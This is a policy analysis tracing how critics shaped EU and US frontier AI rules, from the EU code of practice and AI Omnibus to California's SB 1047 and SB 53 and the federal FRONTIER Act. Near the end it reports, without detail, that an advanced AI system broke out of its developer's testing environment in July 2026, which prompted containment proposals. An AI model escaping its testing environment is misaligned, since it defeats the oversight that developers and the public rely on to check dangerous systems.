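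| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Let independent experts assess the model where appropriate | Obtain an outside assessment before release, unless the model qualifies as sufficiently safe | Use outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified |
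| Risks that every developer must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks; those weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation. Others were for developers to consider | The same four, plus a duty to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights |

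Safety researchers and independent evaluators wanted compulsory outside evaluation, while large developers and their trade associations resisted it. The requirement became firmer between November and March, so industry pressure can't explain the change. But the chairs had presented the first draft as an outline to be filled in, and some of them had supported outside evaluation for years, so they may have intended to require it from the beginning.

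The exception for a failed search helps developers, but it also addresses a practical problem. If there are too few competent evaluators, as CSET's researchers feared, an absolute rule would block releases for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. A reviewer would want to know who decides whether a search was good enough.

Industry groups wanted a shorter list of risks, and the third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory part. Civil society groups protested, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, in a letter to the Commission that March. The final code left discrimination off the compulsory list but required developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

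The timing suggests that the protests helped, but the record contains no stronger evidence, because the chairs introduced their drafts with general accounts of the feedback and did not say who had requested each change. They could have published a table matching changes to requesters for the ten or so most disputed provisions, even though a full table would have been long with 1,000 participants.

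### Complaints about access and legal authority

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the large developers had privileged access to the drafters. The AI Office had invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly took part through written comments and large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for questions from others.

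The Commission had announced the provider workshops at the start, reasoning that providers would have to apply the code. It promised to share minutes with the other participants. The case for consulting companies about the White House's voluntary standards applied here too.

A company that can refuse to sign the code has leverage in a private meeting that a university or charity doesn't have. Minutes help, but they usually record topics, not the exact wording a company asked for. The AI Office could have kept the workshops and published each provider's written requests before the next draft, so that everyone else had time to respond.

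The companies, for their part, complained that the drafts demanded more than the Act did. Outside evaluation is a good test of this complaint. The Act's binding text requires developers to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but doesn't require outsiders to do it. An introductory recital mentions "internal or independent external testing". A developer could fairly conclude that internal testing is enough, though the chairs could fairly reply that the Act leaves the method open and that internal testing alone may miss serious risks.

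The dispute over discrimination is similar, but with the sides reversed. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weaker models discriminate too, which is a reason to leave discrimination out. But the definition also covers effects on fundamental rights, and another recital lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. Both sides accused the chairs of departing from the Act and could cite parts of it in support.

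The chairs' general answer was that consistency with the Act was one of their drafting principles. The Commission answered that signing the code was voluntary. A developer could show compliance in another way, although it might then face more questions from the AI Office. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives confirmed that the code was an adequate way to comply.

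By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The signatures are evidence that some companies could work with the code, but they don't show whether it is strict enough, since companies might also sign because the duties are easy to meet. The Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so signing carried little risk for the first year.

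### The 2026 amendments

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, usually called the AI Omnibus, before most of the rules for high-risk systems had taken effect. The Commission had held a consultation on AI, a call for evidence and a panel of small and medium-sized firms, but it didn't carry out a full impact assessment. The cover of the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) lists only a staff working document, while the cover of the 2021 proposal for the Act refers to an opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board.

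The Commission presented the wider package as technical amendments to reduce costs. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, an analysis by a Berlin think tank, objected that it made substantive changes without properly assessing their effects. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* complained of weak evidence, too little consultation of public-interest groups and a rushed timetable. (EDRi is a network of digital rights groups.)

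According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the second step of the Commission's plan was a "fitness check", a broad evaluation of how the EU's digital laws work together, and the consultation on it closed on 11 March 2026. Parliament agreed its position on the AI Omnibus on 26 March and began negotiating with the Council the same day. The evaluation might have identified which rules needed changing, but it came too late to inform the amendments.

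Critics did affect the text. The Act lets a company decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, but the company must register it in a public database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement. *AI Omnibus*, by the civil liberties organisation ECNL, reports that Parliament and the Council both refused. But they removed two pieces of information from the database, including the company's reason for claiming the exemption, which makes it much harder for outsiders to check whether the claim is justified. Some companies wanted to abolish the duty of some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but the same negotiations preserved it.

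The data protection bodies took part again, publishing a joint opinion on 21 January 2026, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary site. A later article there, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, finds that Parliament's proposal for stricter conditions on processing personal data was in line with that opinion. This is another change that matched a reviewer's request, and it is more persuasive evidence of influence than most, because the bodies formally advise the legislators and had published their request two months before Parliament settled its position.

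Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Adoption came just over seven months after the Commission's proposal, compared with almost 38 months for the original Act.

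The EU had reason to hurry because the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and Parliament wanted to prevent legal uncertainty. If the Commission had spent six months on an impact assessment, the deadline would probably have passed before the EU could move it. But the deadline justified hurrying only the postponement. The regulation also eased requirements for certain businesses and added further prohibited practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The EU could have moved the dates in a short law and given the other changes a proper review.

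The result pleased neither side. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the Commission should never have proposed the law, which it says weakens the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the original Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". A full assessment would have had to estimate the effect of each change, and the two sides could have argued about those estimates, though it would not have reconciled them.

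The bans added in 2026 show how far the standard of review had fallen. They cover AI tools that make fake nude images of people and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. In 2020 the Board had refused to clear the AI Act until staff firmly justified each of its four bans and considered the alternatives. Few people would defend the practices banned in 2026, and the new bans may be right, but the Board issued no opinion that examined where to draw the line or whether existing criminal law already covered the conduct.

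The Commission's 2021 promise to the Board was also narrower than it sounded, because it covered only changes the Commission made to the list of high-risk uses under its delegated power, not legislators' amendments to the Act itself. Adding one use to the list would therefore require an impact assessment, broad consultation and time to adapt, but the EU could rewrite the duties for every use on the list without an impact assessment.

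## California and Congress: what critics asked for and what changed

American legislators publish successive versions of their bills, and sponsors sometimes say whom they listened to. This is enough to apply the four tests of influence (changed text, a matching request, credit to the critic, and no other likely cause) to California's frontier AI bills and the main federal proposal. However, legislators publish nothing like the annex in which the European Commission's staff answered the Regulatory Scrutiny Board point by point.

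### SB 1047 before the veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and an amendment soon limited it to those that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

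Meta, Google, OpenAI, startup investors and several of California's own members of Congress opposed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The largest changes came on 15 August in the Assembly's appropriations committee.

| Provision | Before August | Bill the legislature passed | Critics who wanted the change |
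|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator | A Frontier Model Division | No new division; an existing agency took over some of its work | Anthropic |
| Lawsuits before any harm | The attorney general could seek penalties for any violation | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Anthropic |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, which is a crime | Civil penalties | Startup founders and investors |
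| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | Developers |
| Modified open models | The original developer answered for most modified versions | Whoever spent at least $10 million on the modification answered for it | Open-source developers |

Wiener said that day that he had accepted several but not all of Anthropic's proposals. The changes in the first two rows therefore pass three of the tests, but they do less well on the fourth because, as Amodei later explained, Wiener also needed at least one large AI company not to oppose him. The objection to early lawsuits had merit, as Chilson's scenario of a hostile official suggests, but a sponsor who needs a company's support may accept both its weak and its good arguments.

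Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it anyway on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The $100 million minimum was a concession to critics, meant to reassure startups, but it became part of Newsom's case against the bill. Heavy lobbying may also have influenced him, though it's impossible to tell from the message how much.

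### From the expert group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with outside experts on frontier AI. They included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, who together led the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her startup had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments for three weeks.

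LawAI sent its comments on thresholds on the last day, 8 April. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made five requests:

- Say clearly that a law's thresholds must be updated, because legislators tend to leave this out unless someone champions it.
- Explain how to update them safely, for example by reviewing them on a fixed schedule and stating a purpose that limits what an agency may change.
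- Mention other ways to limit a law's reach, such as exemptions and lighter duties for smaller developers.
- Recommend pairing compute thresholds with tests of what a model can do.
- Add four criteria for choosing a threshold: how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how well it adapts.

The draft report already supported using thresholds and updating them, and Arnold and Bernardo opened LawAI's comments by praising it for both positions. The comments changed nothing on those points, so they fail even the first test. Someone who read only the final report might still credit LawAI for these positions, because LawAI shares them.

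The table follows six subjects from the draft to the statute that California adopted, SB 53.

| Subject | Draft report, March 2025 | Final report, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Discusses weapons and loss of control | Adds that the evidence for both had grown since March | Large developers must assess these risks |
| Whom to cover | Prefers compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer | Same preference | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue |
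| Updating | Says it will be necessary | Wants governments able to replace the metric as well as the number | The state technology department recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides |
| Outside evaluation | Recommends it | Recommends it | Doesn't require it |
| Incident reports | Recommends them | Recommends them | Due within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
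| Whistleblowers | Recommends protection | Recommends protection | Protects certain staff who report a serious danger, even if no one has broken the law |

The recommendations in these rows barely changed between March and June. The clearest change is a sentence added in the first row, but the group could have added it because of an event that spring rather than because of the comments. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons.

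The report's effect on the statute is easier to see. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and said he was following the group's recommendations. Newsom also cited the report when he signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

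Wiener's crediting of the report is not conclusive evidence of its influence. He had already included safety protocols and incident reports in SB 1047, and citing the governor's own experts made another veto less likely. The report more plausibly influenced what he left out of SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement and no general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophes.

The draft report listed three things to consider in choosing a threshold: how early a developer can tell whether a rule applies, how easily the quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it. Under SB 53, the technology department must weigh the same three when it recommends new definitions. A drafter would be unlikely to arrive at that list independently, which suggests that the expert group influenced the law. LawAI's comments on the criteria seem to have had little influence. None of its four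 additional criteria appears separately in the statute, although the statute's preference for simple definitions overlaps with LawAI's call for clarity.

The report also recommended outside evaluation. The July version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped them before the final vote. A researcher who stopped coding outcomes in 2025 would have recorded the recommendation as a failure. Then, on 9 September 2026, Newsom approved one law on certifying independent evaluators (SB 813) and another on registering auditors (AB 1405), according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

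### A discussion draft with something for everyone to oppose

The Great American AI Act had 45 sections and covered much more than frontier safety. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released the 269-page draft for comment on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft absorbed several earlier bipartisan bills.

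The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, shows the range of the bill's provisions. Employers giving notice of mass layoffs would have had to say when AI was a substantial factor. The Labor Department would have forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. Other sections would have extended a cybersecurity law to 2035, created a national computing resource for researchers and commissioned a review of liquid cooling in data centres.

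House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, and describes a "revolt" that included labour unions and consumer advocates. Federal preemption had opponents in both parties. Chip Roy of Texas, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Companies' objections are much harder to find in public, so any changes they won in private would look like the sponsors' own idea.

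LawAI's Charlie Bullock gave the sponsors the most detailed public list of changes. He wanted narrower preemption, somewhat stronger federal powers, a clear consequence when an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate, and better protection for whistleblowers. The draft protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law. Bullock thought this added little because state laws already cover such reports, and he was more worried about employees who see a serious danger that is legal.

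He also wrote that if the sponsors believed the bill's preemption clause covered only the three state frontier laws, as some commentators had argued, they should say so in the text. Under this approach, which he called one-to-one preemption, the federal law would replace state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks with federal rules on the same subjects. He expected that most safety groups, and perhaps child-safety advocates, would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

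### The two federal texts compared

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four co-sponsors, two from each party. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as legislative text for one part of the June draft.

The comparison below draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July entries on preemption and how long orders last come from the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

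| | Discussion draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $50 million in revenue the year before; heavier duties above $500 million | All developers of such models, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending over three years |
| Audits | A licensed auditor every six months for developers above $500 million | A licensed assessor at least every six months for the top tier; a yearly compliance audit, with no licence needed, for the top two |
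| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Power to block a model | No emergency power | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Preemption | State laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | State duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting; the summary mentions no end date |
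| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a violation of federal law | No provision in the summary |

**Scope.** The new tiers cover some companies that the June draft left out and ease the burden on others. Suppose four developers have each trained a model above the threshold.

| Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties in June | Main duties in July |
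|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $30 million | $2 billion | None | Publish model reports; report incidents |
| $200 million | $300 million | $3 billion | Publish model reports; report incidents | Also publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor |
| $900 million | $2 billion | $6 billion | Also publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor every six months | Publish the framework and hire a yearly auditor, who needs no licence |
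| $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | Same as the $900 million company | Framework, yearly audit and licensed assessment |

The July version is better at covering a laboratory that spends heavily before it earns much, but it places weaker requirements on the company in the third row. Under the June version, a licensed auditor would have judged whether that company's safety plan was good enough, while the July audit checks only whether the company followed its plan.

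**Audits.** The July bill's wording for the yearly audit also resembles the Illinois law. Auditors must follow "generally accepted" approaches and have "demonstrated competence". Bullock had called nearly the same phrases in the Illinois law too vague to guarantee a working system, and had praised the June draft for avoiding the problem through licensing. The sponsors moved towards the Illinois model for companies in the middle tier.

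Other changes to the audit provisions fix faults in the June draft, which required companies to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, even if no one had a licence by then. The July bill counts the time from when the government licenses the first assessor with room for a client. This solves the practical problem, but it also lets an official keep the duty from ever beginning by licensing no one. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first licence.

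The June draft would also have made auditors give an opinion on a developer's corrective steps before the developer had to describe those steps to them. The July bill reverses the order. It also adds an exception so that an assessor doesn't lose its licence over an unsafe model if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Without that exception, an assessor would have risked its business by taking on a difficult client. Somebody read the June text closely, but the sponsors haven't said who. It could have been an outside critic, a company's lawyer or the sponsors' own staff.

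(The July bill could use another such reader. Its definitions have numbers, but other clauses cite them by letter, apparently because an earlier version used letters.)

The commerce secretary could block a model by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, so the secretary could restrict a model for up to 135 days before needing a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day. These terms are much closer to what Mowshowitz wanted than those in Anthropic's leaked bill, which required the government to win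 in court before blocking a model.

The same section limits the government, since no federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means. This limit looks like a response to the order against Fable 5. It might not prevent a similar order, because officials could cite another reason, such as foreign espionage.

**Preemption.** Trahan's summary lists transparency, auditing and incident reporting as the subjects to be preempted, the same three as in Bullock's proposal, and names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. It also says that states could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The Texas ban on building systems to produce child sexual abuse material, which Bullock expected the June clause to override, would therefore probably survive. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive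 too, because they fall outside the three subjects.

The summary says that states could not impose "new" obligations, but the laws it names already exist, so a reviewer should make sure the clause specifies whether their current duties continue. The reviewer should also check whether the July clause is permanent, because the summary mentions no sunset, whereas the June preemption would have ended after three years. If it is permanent, the sponsors have replaced a broad, temporary restriction with a narrow, lasting one. Bullock's worry that Congress would lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely would then apply more strongly to catastrophic risks than before.

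### One request followed through four texts

LawAI's 2025 advice to California about updating thresholds reappears in the federal June draft. In language close to SB 53's, the draft would have required the director of the federal AI standards centre to recommend new definitions each year from 2028, though Congress would have had to enact any change. The draft kept roughly one of the California experts' three considerations, whether a company can tell that a rule applies to it.

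The FRONTIER Act goes further and would let a new under secretary of commerce change the thresholds by regulation, after public comment. The bill requires a review at least every two years and 180 days' notice before a change takes effect. The stated purpose of the thresholds is to cover developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and exclude others. Arnold and Bernardo had recommended each of these features to California.

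The match is close, but it is weak evidence that LawAI influenced the bill. Fifteen months separate the two texts, nobody credits LawAI, and experienced drafters often include review dates and notice periods when they delegate power to an agency. The bill also departs from LawAI on an essential point. Arnold and Bernardo warned that a threshold can become too high as well as too low, but under the bill the under secretary could only raise the thresholds.

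The one-way rule matters because the bill also tells the under secretary to account for improvements in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer could match a model at the 10^26 threshold with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later. The under secretary would have no power to cover the smaller model, even if they agreed it was just as dangerous. The rule protects companies from an overzealous regulator, but a minimum threshold in the statute would do that too.

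### Who can claim the federal changes

In the release announcing the bill, Representative Scott Peters of California said he had backed the first draft in order to develop a better bill, and added, "Thanks to input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates, that process worked" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

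Peters named no critic and no clause, so his thanks don't show that any particular change was made because a critic asked for it. He also had a reason to be generous, since many in his party had rejected the draft he supported. His statement is good evidence that the sponsors heard from outsiders, but much weaker evidence about which outsiders influenced the changes.

| Bullock's request | FRONTIER Act | Result | Main rival explanation |
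|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the preemption | Limits it to three subjects | Met | Opposition in both parties |
| Strengthen federal powers | Adds emergency orders | Met | The order against Fable 5 |
| Say what happens when safeguards are inadequate | An assessor must alert the commerce secretary if the danger is imminent | Partly met | The new emergency power |
| Protect whistleblowers who report legal but dangerous work | Contains no whistleblower section | Not met | The sponsors cut the bill down to one subject |

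Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix both the audit and the whistleblower provisions. The audit fix applies only when safeguards are inadequate and disaster is imminent. If an assessor finds the safeguards inadequate but disaster isn't imminent, the company must describe how it will respond, and the assessor gives an opinion on that response. The bill lists penalties for refusing access or failing to report, but not for leaving the safeguards inadequate. It requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the June draft contained a similar instruction, and Bullock doubted that courts would let an agency base much regulation on it.

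The whistleblower section disappeared instead of improving. A private signal from a sponsor's office is therefore poor evidence that a critic has won anything.

Partisan opposition is a strong alternative explanation for the narrower preemption clause. The bill's six sponsors, three of them Democrats, needed more Democratic support, and narrower preemption would also have made the bill easier to accept for Republicans who dislike overriding states. The sponsors could have seen this without reading any legal analysis. But political opposition explains why they narrowed the clause better than it explains the particular line they drew, which closely matches LawAI's proposal. They may also have intended that line from the start and made it explicit, as he had invited them to do.

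The narrowing of the omnibus bill accounts for the loss of the layoff notices and workforce forecasts, so those cuts should not be counted as a victory for critics of those sections. Obernolte was already moving other parts separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that by late June the House science committee had approved his bill to put the AI standards centre into law. The narrowing explains less about preemption. The June draft's frontier rules already covered transparency, audits and incidents, yet the sponsors had paired them with much broader preemption, and dropping the sections on schools and data centres did not require them to change that.

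The containment failures of July explain the bill's urgency better than they explain its wording. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in the same release that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The printed bill dates from the morning of 22 July, and the summary of its emergency power seems to date from the day before. If the sponsors had written the bill in response to the failures, they would have had only a few days to draft a detailed procedure for orders, hearings and appeals.

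A month later, another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still trying to add containment language because of the incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). This suggests that the sponsors had not written the bill around the incident.

The June order against Fable 5 is a stronger rival explanation for the emergency power. It came eight days after the discussion draft and almost six weeks before the bill, and it gave lawmakers an example of a shutdown without a proper procedure. Bullock used the same episode to argue for legislation, so the influence of his essay can't be separated from that of the order.

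Outside critics collectively probably helped narrow the preemption clause. LawAI may have supplied the dividing line, but the public record doesn't prove it. Events probably contributed more to the emergency power than any reviewer did. Drafts dated between 4 June and 21 July would test these judgments, particularly if they showed whether the three-subject list appeared before or after LawAI's essay.

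### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Some people who want light regulation support the bill. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks, because it licenses organisations to judge developers' safety plans instead of writing technical standards into law. Subramanyam, who co-sponsored it, described it as imperfect and only a first step.

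The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral on 23 July to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, and lists no later action. Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Lau and colleagues report that Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills. The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed on 29 September.

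The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have reached a floor vote by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill, and could revise it again before doing so.
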